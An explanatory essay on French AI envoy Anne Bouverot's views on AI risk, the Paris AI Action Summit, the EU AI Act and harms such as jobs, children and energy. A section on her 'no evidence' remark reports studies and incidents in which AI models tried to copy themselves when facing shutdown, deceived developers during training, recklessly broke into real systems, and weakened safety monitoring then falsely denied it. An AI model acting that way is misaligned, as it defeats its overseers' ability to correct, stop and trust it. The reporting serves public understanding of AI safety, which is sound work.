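# Anne Bouverot on AI risk, existential risk and regulation

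## Who Anne Bouverot is and where her views are recorded

Anne Bouverot is a French technology executive and, since 2024, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for artificial intelligence. She co-chaired the commission that drew up proposals for France's AI strategy in 2023–24. She then led preparations for the AI Action Summit, which brought heads of state and technology companies to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

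Bouverot's name comes up in arguments about AI risk mostly because of that summit. The first summit in the series, which Britain hosted in 2023, focused on catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a society or larger, through misuse of AI or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Existential risk is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, in which AI causes human extinction or humanity permanently loses power over its future. Safety was one of five themes at Bouverot's summit, alongside work, culture, public uses of AI and governance. Some people welcomed this as a correction to hype. Others, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought it downgraded safety.

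### Career and current posts

Bouverot studied mathematics at the École normale supérieure (ENS), an elite university in Paris, and earned a doctorate in AI there in the early 1990s. She then left the field because she did not expect AI to affect society any time soon. In December 2024 she joked about having misjudged its pace, saying, "This is how much of a crystal ball I had."

She spent the first twenty years of her career at the telecoms company Orange, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Anne Bouverot*. In the early 2010s she became director general of GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile operators, which promotes common technical standards. She has described that job as diplomacy as much as telecommunications, and it may explain why she proposes standards whenever someone asks her how to hold companies to their promises. She then ran Morpho, a French facial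 recognition and biometrics firm, until its acquisition in 2017. Later she co-founded the Fondation Abeona, a nonprofit that promotes "responsible AI", and her work there led to her becoming co-chair of the government's commission.

One evening in early 2024, while Bouverot was finishing the commission's report, an aide to Macron phoned to offer her the job of envoy. The post is unpaid. She also advises several public and private technology companies, which readers may want to bear in mind when she talks about regulating the industry.

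In late 2026 she appears to hold three public posts. Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, a speaker profile for its 2026 conference, lists two of them, special envoy for AI and chair of the ENS board. The World Economic Forum's biography had called her envoy "to the AI Action Summit", so the job seems to have continued after the event. The third is co-chair of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, a 17-member council that advises the French government on AI and digital policy. Her co-chair is Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency. ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum* reported that a minister, Clara Chappaz, announced the council in June 2025. Its mandate runs from 2025 to 2027, according to *Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies,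 so her term should still be running.

### The summits and the AI Act

Most of what Bouverot has said about risk refers to two things: the series of summits and a European law.

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Participants worried that terrorists might use AI to build weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. A handful of companies agreed to give governments priority access to their models so that officials could test them before release. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, took place largely online. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments there to identify, assess and manage the risks of their systems, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

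The Paris summit was the third, with India as co-chair. Bouverot described the schedule in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) as a weekend of events on AI and creation, a day for companies, investors, academics and civil society, then a day for heads of state. Sessions ran in parallel on five themes: safety, AI for the public good, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

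France has since returned to the subject of the first summit. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), dated 9 November, announced that states, AI developers and researchers had committed to concrete action on the safety of the most advanced models. This is evidence of French policy but does not by itself show what Bouverot thinks.

The law is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024. Most of it regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, it requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. For a third tier, it mainly requires companies to be open, for instance by telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. Other uses carry almost no new obligations.

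Sorting by use works badly for general-purpose AI models, because they can do many kinds of task and other firms can build them into many products, so nobody can say in advance how they will be used. The Act therefore has separate rules for these models, and these are the provisions that come closest to catastrophic risk. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this top group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a key role in applying the rules on general-purpose models, according to France's economic and social council (CESE, 2025).

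### The Commission and the quarrel over its members

The French government set up its Artificial Intelligence Commission ("the Commission") in September 2023 to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution", which sounds more like an industrial mission than a risk assessment. Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired it. The Commission had 15 members, including the two chairs, and 15 rapporteurs assisted them. They met on Fridays at the Collège de France.

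Bouverot described the work to members of parliament on 26 March 2024, two weeks after the Commission gave its report to Macron. The minutes, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), come from parliament's office for assessing science and technology. She said that the Commission heard more than 600 people and consulted about 7,000 more through Agora, a public consultation app. The report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), gives a figure of 600 hearings, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. The Commission made 25 recommendations, at a cost of €5 billion of public money a year for five years. Aghion compared that with the roughly €3 billion over eight years that France had committed until then, and said the new sum was 0.3% of total public spending.

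Pause IA, a French campaign group that wants to halt the race towards more powerful AI, complained that the Commission included industry figures but no AI safety specialists.

The list of members confirms the first half of the complaint. Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, France's leading AI developer. Yann Le Cun was at Meta and Joëlle Barral at Google. Mensch's membership is the most awkward, because Mistral, like the French government, lobbied for softer rules under the AI Act. Le Cun had publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. On the second half, the report groups the Commission's expertise under five headings, none of which is safety: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international experience.

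The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's closest thing to a reply is its account of its own method. It says its members served in a personal capacity and reached their conclusions independently of government and parliament, after "open, adversarial discussions" among people of differing views. A body advising France on how to build AI also needs some members who build it. These points are a better defence against a charge of bias than against one of omission, because the Commission had no specialist on loss of control to offer an opposing view. The 600 hearings may have filled part of the gap, but witnesses had no vote on the text. Nobody raised the matter at the March hearing.

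### What each kind of record can prove

Within about a year, Bouverot spoke as a Commission chair, as a government envoy and in a personal capacity. People repeat quotations from that period without much care about which role she was speaking in, or whether the words were hers.

The best record of her own words is the podcast she recorded in Washington with the host Tammy Haddad on 19 July 2024, released six days later as Washington AI Network's *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (2024). The transcript includes the questions, and her answers are long enough to show her reasoning, but it contains mistakes. It attributes the remark "You are a great diplomat" to Bouverot, although this is almost certainly Haddad teasing her. It also refers to safety procedures in the "Hilton's Industry", presumably the health industry. The transcript is good evidence of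 her arguments, but anyone who relies on her exact wording should check the recording.

Her "we" also refers to different groups: sometimes the Commission ("the report we just delivered"), sometimes France ("We France volunteered") and often the summit team. When Haddad asked whether the results of safety tests would ever come out, she answered "I think it has to", which is about as personal an opinion as an envoy usually gives in that role. Still, when she defends a policy at length and with her own reasons, she publicly endorses it, so a statement made as "we" can be used cautiously as evidence of her views.

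Edited interviews are weaker evidence of her views, since a journalist picks the sentences and writes the text around them. Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024) has a reliable headline, because it appeared a week after the podcast recording in which she had said that governments should "move to concrete actions". The headline of Context's *Q&A*, on shielding children from AI, is an editor's paraphrase. The trickiest case is an American magazine profile of February 2025, where she says, "There's no evidence of that risk today." Here "that risk" refers to the reporter's sentence about AI escaping human control, and the reader has to trust that the reporter asked her about the same risk.

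Parliamentary minutes condense what each person said into tidy written French, so they are evidence that Bouverot took a position before parliament on a given day, but not of her exact words. An English quotation from them is a translation of a summary. The minutes do name each speaker, which matters because she rarely appeared alone. In March 2024, Aghion said that AI called for neither excessive pessimism nor excessive optimism, while Bouverot's own phrase was "optimisme raisonné" (reasoned optimism). At an Assemblée nationale round table in early 2025, she spoke alongside Benoît Tabaka of Google France and Julien Nocetti of the foreign ministry, who stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

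The Commission's report is the easiest source to misuse, because its chapter on whether people should be afraid of AI does not necessarily give Bouverot's own views. According to the report, its members gave the text their "general approval" and it represents "a majority consensus". She put her name to the whole report and defended it, but any particular sentence could be hers, Le Cun's or a compromise.

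Her presentation to parliament is somewhat better evidence of her priorities, because in it she picked out seven of the 25 recommendations, though she introduced them as the ones that "we" found especially important. They covered training, investment in companies, computing power, personal data, culture, public research and world governance. The report's proposal to give France the capacity to evaluate AI systems was not among them.

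Two remarks by other people could easily be mistaken for Bouverot's. In the same magazine profile, Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, said that much "existential harm rhetoric" does not translate into anything policymakers can do now. Senator Stéphane Piednoir called for less science fiction and more action at the March 2024 hearing, which he chaired with a colleague. He said it in his opening remarks, before Bouverot had spoken, and was talking about fears of mass unemployment and hopes of miraculous growth, not extinction. His remark is easy to attribute to Bouverot because she went on to organise an "Action Summit" and later said, of the mood around Bletchley Park, that "there was a bit of a science fiction moment".

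## Why she moved catastrophic risk from the centre of the debate

In March 2024 Bouverot told members of parliament at a hearing that AI brought risks, especially to society and the environment, and that people had noticed some of the risks of social media too late. According to the Assemblée nationale minutes, she did not mention extinction or loss of control. Over the next year she gave several reasons for keeping those subjects in the background, some much better than others.

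### Her reasons, July 2024 to February 2025

In the July 2024 Washington AI Network podcast, Haddad asked why France had dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name. Bouverot replied that safety tends to focus attention on risks and so "prevent people from being on the front foot". The word "action" was meant to show that, after two summits, governments were not "just meeting to meet". She also doubted that safety topics such as red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) or frontier models (the most advanced ones) would interest ordinary citizens. She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with the climate.

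Another answer in that interview probably explains more, though it has had less attention. The interview was recorded on the day of the CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, and Haddad asked whether such failures put more pressure on her. Bouverot replied that ChatGPT, Claude and similar models were not critical systems. Losing access to a chatbot is annoying, she said, but it does not delay anyone's flight, and special procedures become necessary when an industry such as aviation starts to use the models. On this view, the danger depends on what people use a model for. People who worry about loss of control think the model itself could be the problem, because it might act in ways that nobody intended, whatever it is used for.

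By early 2025 she was blunter about loss of control, saying "There's no evidence of that risk today" in a magazine profile published shortly before the Paris summit. She said the Bletchley Park summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, in "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that the global discussion had since turned to tangible effects. She was happy about the change but did not claim credit for it. She wanted the Paris summit to start from "the level of scientific consensus", whatever that turned out to be.

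At the Assemblée nationale round table on 5 February 2025, she also told members of parliament that training and experimentation would demystify AI. The more people understood it, she said, the more they would see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks instead of science fiction. She likes to quote Marie Curie on this: "Nothing in life is to be feared, it is only to be understood."

That may well be true of someone who has only met AI in films, but it is less convincing as a reply to specialists. Some of the people who understand AI best are among the most frightened of it, while others, such as Le Cun, are not frightened at all, so understanding AI does not seem to determine whether someone fears it. Curie's own case also weakens the argument, since she died of a blood disorder that her work with radiation probably caused.

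### What happened to the agenda

Safety, the main subject at Bletchley Park, became one of five themes in Paris. Because the sessions ran in parallel, participants had to choose between the safety discussions and others, and could miss safety altogether. When Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the round table, listed the themes for his colleagues, he called this one "l'avènement d'une IA de confiance", roughly "the arrival of trustworthy AI", rather than "safety". His phrase could cover almost anything from a biased hiring tool to a rogue superintelligence.

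Bouverot described her approach as "broadening the conversation, compared to Bletchley Park". The agenda was broader in most respects, with more room for work, culture and the environment, but it did not mention the possibility that an AI system might escape human control, which was one of the two fears that had brought governments to Bletchley.

In July 2024 Bouverot told Washington AI Network that she wanted to continue safety testing and review the companies' existing promises without adding to them. The technical work went on, but one of the main reasons for doing it was no longer on the programme.

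Bouverot's opening statement to the Assemblée nationale shows what she wanted at the centre of the debate instead of catastrophic risk. She announced a foundation for public interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI, and spoke of a "clear" economic objective of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI.

### The Commission's chapter on fear

Much of this thinking was already in the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report of March 2024, although the report was a collective work and its words may not be hers. In section 1.2, the Commission asked "Faut-il avoir peur de l'IA ?" (should we be afraid of AI?) and answered no, "but as with any tool, we must be vigilant".

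The argument compares AI with earlier technologies. People once feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, which was nonsense, but railways did cause real accidents and public authorities had to respond. By 1900 people worried about being electrocuted in the street. AI, on this account, is another useful technology whose risks call for a proportionate response, and that response should vary with the use, since a medical tool and an advertising tool can go wrong in different ways.

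The Commission then sorted the risks into three groups. Risks of imperfection include false answers and biased training data. The Commission was fairly relaxed about malicious use. It saw no sign that AI would permanently favour cybercriminals over their opponents, or that generative AI made physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. For the weapons claim, it cited only a RAND study on biological attacks.

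The Commission discussed existential risk under systemic risks. It wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence at every task, "let alone" threaten humanity. It said such prospects were hypothetical, might never materialise and could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". But it thought they warranted vigilance, so it recommended that France build the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems and spot new risks as they emerged. People who summarise the chapter as a dismissal often omit this recommendation. It is a good one, and Bouverot's later remarks would have been stronger if she had included it.

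The word "yet" weakens the argument, because people who warn about extinction are mostly talking about future systems, and saying that today's are too weak is not much of an answer to them. In section 1.12, the Commission itself recommended preparing for an AI smarter than humans. It predicted that machines would gradually overtake people in more and more areas, on an uncertain timetable. Its darker version of that future includes manipulated information, displaced workers and power concentrated in a few companies, but it does not consider whether people could still correct or switch off the machines that had overtaken them. The railway comparison has a similar gap, because societies learned to run railways safely by having accidents and surviving them.

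Pause IA, the campaign group that complained about the Commission's membership, also said that the Commission had confused two public warnings from 2023 in this chapter and got the number of signatories wrong. Both criticisms are correct. The English edition refers to a declaration by "60 AI experts and world-famous personalities" that put the risk of extinction on a par with pandemics and nuclear conflict, but the footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023.

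The extinction warning was a different document, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 30 May 2023). More than 350 people had signed it, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Commission also wrote that the signatories feared extinction "caused by out-of-control AI", but the warning does not specify a cause.

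This careless error does little damage to the Commission's argument, which does not depend on a headcount, but it makes the worry look smaller and more eccentric than it was. The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the pioneering AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Center for AI Safety noted that leaders from Meta, Le Cun's employer, had not signed.

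### The people who were glad of the change

Many people thought the Bletchley Park summit had been a mistake. Headlines at the time called it "a waste of time" and a "doom-obsessed mess". Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute who attended, found the focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face said it had "drowned out a lot of the other types of concerns". Researchers had already spent years working on biased algorithms and disinformation, but when governments took up AI risk, they immediately focused on more speculative dangers.

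Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made the point in a London speech on the summit's opening day. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health care plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her example stretches the meaning of "existential", but it has a victim and a decision that someone can reverse, and a minister can act on it immediately. It is much harder to say what a minister should do about a superintelligence that does not exist.

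Some critics go further and argue that talk of extinction helps the industry. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* cites Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised American companies' "voluntary rules" moments later and within months was pushing to water down much of the AI Act. The sequence is suggestive but does not prove a causal link. France is a fairly good counterexample, because its government also lobbied for a softer Act but went on to host a summit that played existential risk down. Governments that want weaker rules seem able to pursue them whether they stress existential risk or play it down.

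People with other concerns also approved. Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at the Sorbonne, told DirectIndustry (2025) that the series of AI summits was "heading in the right direction", but then talked about European sovereignty, standards and alliances.

### The people who were not

Stuart Russell said that people concerned about safety believed the summit had "downgraded" it. To him this looked like an attempt to tell companies that France would "charge ahead" and place no obligations on those who wanted to do business there.

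Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns against existential risks from AI, said France seemed to want "a French industry fair". That description fits part of the summit. There was a business day at Station F, the big Paris start-up campus, and Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale that the event was a chance to promote French solutions and companies. But the description is unfair to the summit as a whole, which also devoted a theme to public interest AI and asked unions how to manage changes at work.

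Bengio made the most substantial case. He had led the International AI Safety Report 2025, which came out the month before the summit with the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It was modelled on the UN's climate assessments, so it was about the closest thing the field had to the scientific consensus Bouverot wanted to work from. Experts disagreed widely about how likely AI was to escape human control, but Bengio argued that nobody could still dismiss the possibility as science fiction. He said recent papers showed systems with "emergent self-preservation goals". He invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that a grave possible harm can justify preventive action before scientists have settled how likely it is. Governments have applied it to the environment and to human cloning.

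He did not want Bouverot to drop the rest of her programme, and said he "completely" embraced the organisers' aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, suggested combining this aim with safety by asking countries that receive help with AI to uphold good safety practices in return.

Bouverot replied that a summit has to choose: "We don't want to solve everything—we can't, nobody can." This is a good argument against letting catastrophic risk take over the agenda again, but it only weakly supports leaving loss of control off entirely, since one session among dozens would have taken very little of the summit's time. Precaution has no obvious stopping point, and a government that acted on every grave possibility would never do anything else. But Bengio was asking for attention and preparation, which are among the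 less demanding precautions.

### What "no evidence" could mean

Bouverot's sentence about evidence is true or false depending on what she meant by it.

She may have meant that there had never been an AI system that its operators could not stop. No such case was known in February 2025. The word "today" supports this reading, and so does the Commission's remark that no AI could "yet" do such a thing. But the lack of past cases does not support her conclusion, because the right time to think about reactor meltdowns was before the first one happened.

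Two warning signs had appeared in December 2024, so if she meant that there were none, she was wrong. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave leading models a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to a new server, and they sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research found that a version of Claude had deceived its developers during training. Russell said that people had written about such behaviour for a decade and that it was now happening.

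In these tests, the researchers invented the shutdown scenario, and the attempts at copying failed. A model that schemes in an invented scenario might behave well in real work. The tests are decent evidence that models can deceive people under some conditions, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

The remaining possibility is that she meant there was no scientific consensus, which would fit her other comments in the profile. Experts did not agree on how likely loss of control was. But "no evidence" is a misleading description of that disagreement, because experts who disagree about a probability usually have some evidence and weigh it differently.

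The situation changed in 2026. Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* noted that Anthropic, Meta and other companies had reported incidents while testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In October, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied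 it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, or close to one. The agents did act against their operators' wishes, which is half of what loss of control means. But the companies found out and could still intervene, although an agent that weakens its own monitoring does interfere with their ability to find out. Anthropic's cases also look more like reckless pursuit of assigned tasks than the self-preservation that worries Bengio. Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from a handful of incidents.

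The break-ins do rule out the claim that there are no warning signs outside invented scenarios. They also weaken Bouverot's argument from July 2024 that the danger depends on the use. They happened during testing, when nobody had put Anthropic's models in charge of an airline, and testing is supposed to catch such behaviour before anyone relies on a model.

### Whether the world had moved on

Bouverot's claim that the debate had shifted was a fair description of politics in early 2025. California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks the previous September, and Donald Trump had just repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Even Bengio agreed that business people felt the conversation had moved on, though he said concern was growing among scientists.

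The political focus soon shifted again. By November 2025, several legal texts addressed loss of control, including a new California law and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the AI Act (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Bengio also continued to raise the issue, and in December 2025 his *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* named loss of control to rogue AIs as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk.

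On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He wanted countries to agree on red lines and called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety "before it is too late", Prothom Alo reported. In November he criticised the world's governance of AI as almost medieval, according to Euronews' *Le chef des droits de l’ONU alerte* (2026).

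Türk is not an AI scientist, and he said he shared the concerns of "industry insiders", which AlgorithmWatch would no doubt use against him. His speech is poor evidence that the risk is real, but it is good evidence about the state of the debate, particularly because one might have expected a human rights office to side with Mitchell and Wachter. France had also shifted by then, holding its own meeting on the safety of the most advanced models that same November.

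It is unclear whether Bouverot has shifted with it. Her last known statement on loss of control dates from February 2025, before any of these incidents, and she does not appear to have spoken publicly about it, or about superintelligence, in 2026. Her "no evidence" remark is best quoted with its date.

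## The harms and inequalities she puts first

In early 2025, Bouverot saw no evidence of loss of control over AI, but she has raised many other concerns, including jobs, children, faked videos, electricity and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. She also thinks it is a problem in itself that much of the world has so little access to AI, whereas many people who talk about AI risk focus mostly on how to stop it from hurting people.

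### Work

Bouverot expects most jobs to change and only some to vanish. In her July 2024 podcast with Washington AI Network, she said people first think "Oh my gosh, all the jobs will disappear in two years", then realise that this is not happening so fast. She said some jobs go and others appear, but about 80% stay and change. She gave no source for the 80%, so it is probably best read as "most".

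If a job changes but survives, the person doing it needs training and the employer has to reorganise the work. Bouverot wants companies to discuss this with unions, because "you cannot do this transformation against the unions", and she recommended Germany's long tradition of high-level talks. She thought a "win win" of higher productivity and better jobs was possible. In October 2025 she sounded a little less sure that this would happen by itself, telling Context that workers needed social protection and that "we need to steer AI" towards helping people do their jobs instead of replacing them.

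In February 2025, Maud Petit, a centrist member of parliament, asked Bouverot what evidence she had for reassuring people about jobs. According to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris* (2025), Bouverot cited a study by her co-chair Aghion and said it showed productivity gains at firms that had invested early in AI. That does not quite answer the question, since a firm can become more productive by employing fewer people.

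Aghion told OPECST in March 2024 that the Commission had studied a large sample of French firms, supplied by the national statistics office Insee, with three or four years of hindsight. Overall, firms that had adopted AI created more jobs than they cut. He said this was because AI made these firms more competitive, so they grew, and the growth outweighed the work that machines took over. But firms that used AI for administration or marketing seemed to lose jobs in those departments.

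Pause IA objected to the Commission's use of this study, which is a shaky basis for reassurance. In March 2024 there were three or four years of hindsight, so the firms had adopted AI by about 2020, well before ChatGPT came out, and the study covers an older kind of AI. The firms had also chosen to adopt it, and perhaps those already growing had the most money to spend on new technology. And if AI helps a firm win customers from its rivals, the rivals may lose as many jobs as the firm gains. That possibility is hard to ignore because Aghion's explanation relies on competitiveness.

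Researchers have since studied generative AI itself. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, France's central bank, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do the tasks or help with them. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gave the study's figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) mentioned a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

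So far Bouverot's prediction has held up fairly well for people who already have jobs, but much less well for people looking for their first one. AI may not explain the whole fall, because interest rates also rose from 2022 and some exposed industries, such as tech, are sensitive to them. But the pattern is a problem for her remedies, because a graduate whom nobody has hired has no employer to retrain them and no union to bargain for them. Her proposal to teach AI alongside subjects like law, history and finance would reach that graduate, but it only helps if firms are still hiring juniors.

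Firms' forecasts of AI's effect on employment differ. Genre and Parpais reported that some 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected a moderately negative effect over the next three years. Bouverot's view has some support from a euro-area survey, also reported by the Banque de France (2026), in which manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine the total effect, and noted that some companies blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Its caution seems right, and it counts against confident optimism as much as against predictions of mass unemployment.

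### Children

In the October 2025 interview with Context, Bouverot said people had first thought of social media as "quite innocuous" and were only now realising what it could do to children. She listed "self-image, self-esteem, suicide" as harms of social media, though Context's introduction presents them as dangers of AI. She said children and teenagers already use AI heavily, so governments should act now to prevent "similar or new harms".

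She wanted guardrails and mentioned that France was considering age limits for social media, but she did not say what a guardrail on a chatbot should look like. An age limit would fit oddly with some of her other views. She wants children to learn about AI from nursery school, and in February 2025 she told the Assemblée nationale that pupils should have every possible tool, particularly the youngest, because they take to the technology so quickly. Schools can teach children about AI without giving them unlimited use of it, but she did not say what limits she would set.

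Because the companies are global, Bouverot thought national rules would not be enough. She said France planned to put the subject on the agenda of the G7 summit it was due to host in June 2026. Her remark is good evidence of what France intended but does not show that the other governments agreed to anything.

### Disinformation and deepfakes

When a senator asked about deepfakes and fraud at the March 2024 hearing, Bouverot suggested watermarking AI-generated videos so that people can tell where they came from. She also said it was important to "condamner" (which can mean "condemn" or "punish") fraudulent or anti-democratic uses. She wanted people of all ages to learn about the risks, so that they would look more critically at AI-generated images. She pointed to a new institute on AI and society, independent of the big technology companies, as a place for research into these risks. The ENS,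 whose board she chairs, was one of its two founders.

Watermarks work best when the people making content are not trying to deceive anyone. A forger can pick a tool that does not add them, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to switch them off. This is a particular problem for Bouverot, who wants more open models. She was right not to rely on watermarks alone, but the police still have to find the forgers, and a sceptical public may start to doubt real videos too.

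### Energy and water

Bouverot openly criticised her own Commission on only one subject, the environment. She told OPECST that the Commission's members regretted not having dealt with it better, and that there was little data on AI's environmental impact. Buyers compared models by technology, efficiency and price, and she wanted them to be able to compare environmental impact too.

That is roughly the idea behind the Coalition for Sustainable AI, an informal group that she promoted for the Paris summit. Nvidia, IBM and Hugging Face were early supporters. The Coalition planned to standardise how AI's environmental impact is measured, with an observatory to cover data centres, individual queries and industrial uses. It would also encourage more efficient hardware and software through rankings and possibly research prizes. Sasha Luccioni, Hugging Face's climate lead, said this was needed because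 "nobody has all of the numbers". AI companies often do not reveal how long they trained a model, and data centre owners do not publish details of the energy their chips use.

An informal coalition cannot force companies to publish their figures, and those with the worst figures have the least reason to do so voluntarily. A long list of members would therefore prove little, but the Coalition will have achieved something if its members publish figures they used to keep private.

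Bouverot's environmental aims also conflict with her economic ones. When Dominique Voynet, a Green member of parliament, complained in February 2025 that an AI query used ten times as much energy as an ordinary search, Bouverot recommended smaller models built for specific uses. Yet at the same hearing she said that France had to increase its computing capacity, and presented its surplus of low-carbon electricity as an advantage in attracting data centres. Low-carbon electricity reduces the emissions from training a model, but not the amount of electricity used. And if smaller models make AI cheaper, people may use it more.

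### Dependence on a few foreign companies

Smaller models also serve another of her aims, making Europe less dependent on American and Chinese technology. She told the Assemblée nationale that she wanted a "third way" built on small, specialised, open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

The reason is partly money. In March 2024 Bouverot recalled Mira Murati, then OpenAI's head of technology, telling her that the company had to ask Microsoft for another supercomputer when ChatGPT took off. Few European firms can get computing power that way. Open source lets them build on other people's work, and Bouverot also suggested sharing computing capacity and perhaps asking the big cloud companies for a "societal contribution". She also had a cultural reason, since she did not want companies to train their models mainly on the data and culture of English-speaking countries.

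Bouverot's best example of what open source could do was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model seemed to match American ones at much lower cost. She took this as proof that newcomers could compete, but added that the model could give slanted answers to some political questions. Nocetti, the foreign ministry adviser on the same panel, pointed out that the model was not fully open because the company had not published all its data.

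At the February 2025 hearing, Bouverot and Sophia Chikirou, a left-wing member, also disagreed about whether Bloom, an open model that French public researchers had helped to build, existed. When Bouverot said it did, Chikirou replied, "No, I checked yesterday!" Bouverot said that it was still available on Hugging Face and that researchers used it, but then argued that useful applications would matter more than the models themselves. That is sensible, although it makes owning a French model sound less important than the talk of sovereignty implies.

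By October 2025 Bouverot was describing Europe's task as a balance between adoption and sovereignty. These goals conflict because, for many French companies, the quickest way to adopt AI is to buy an American product, and each purchase strengthens the suppliers she wants Europe to rely on less.

### Access and public interest AI

In poorer countries, the more basic problem is taking part in AI at all. Bouverot told Washington AI Network that people in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe needed to hear "that they can participate" in AI, and said she heard this wherever she went. She uses the term "public interest AI" for the shared data, computing power, tools and training that would let them take part. She wanted the training to be practical and to start from what people hoped to do in their own country.

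A lack of access to AI can be considered a harm, not just a missing benefit. Haddad suggested that AI would not work as well for society unless everyone believed it was for them, and Bouverot agreed "completely". A stronger argument, which fits her remarks although she did not make it, is that people who lack computing power, or data in their own language, cannot build AI for their own needs and have to take whatever foreign companies choose to sell them. Safety tests do not solve this, because a model could pass them all and still be useless in their language. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, gives the example of a farmer in rural India who wants to look up a dying plant but speaks a language that today's AI can barely handle.

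Bouverot's example of what shared data can do is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. DeepMind trained it on a public database that biologists had filled over decades. It is a good example, but it also shows that a rich company may be best placed to exploit a public resource. That is presumably why she wants to share computing power and training as well.

The inequalities in AI involve pay as well as access. At the February 2025 hearing, Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green member, asked what France or Europe was doing for the underpaid workers in Kenya, Madagascar and India who prepare data for AI companies. When Bouverot next spoke, she discussed energy and computing power, and the minutes contain no answer from her to his question.

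### Current AI

Current AI, the foundation launched at the Paris summit, is the main vehicle for public interest AI. Macron said it would give many partners access to data, infrastructure and computing power, according to Fortune's *France tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation* (2025). Bouverot expected governments to provide 50% of its money, industry 25% and philanthropists 25%.

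Fuchs, who chaired the February hearing, described the foundation as having €2.5 billion over five years, but that figure was a fundraising target, in dollars. The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives the initial investment as $400 million and the five-year aim as $2.5 billion.

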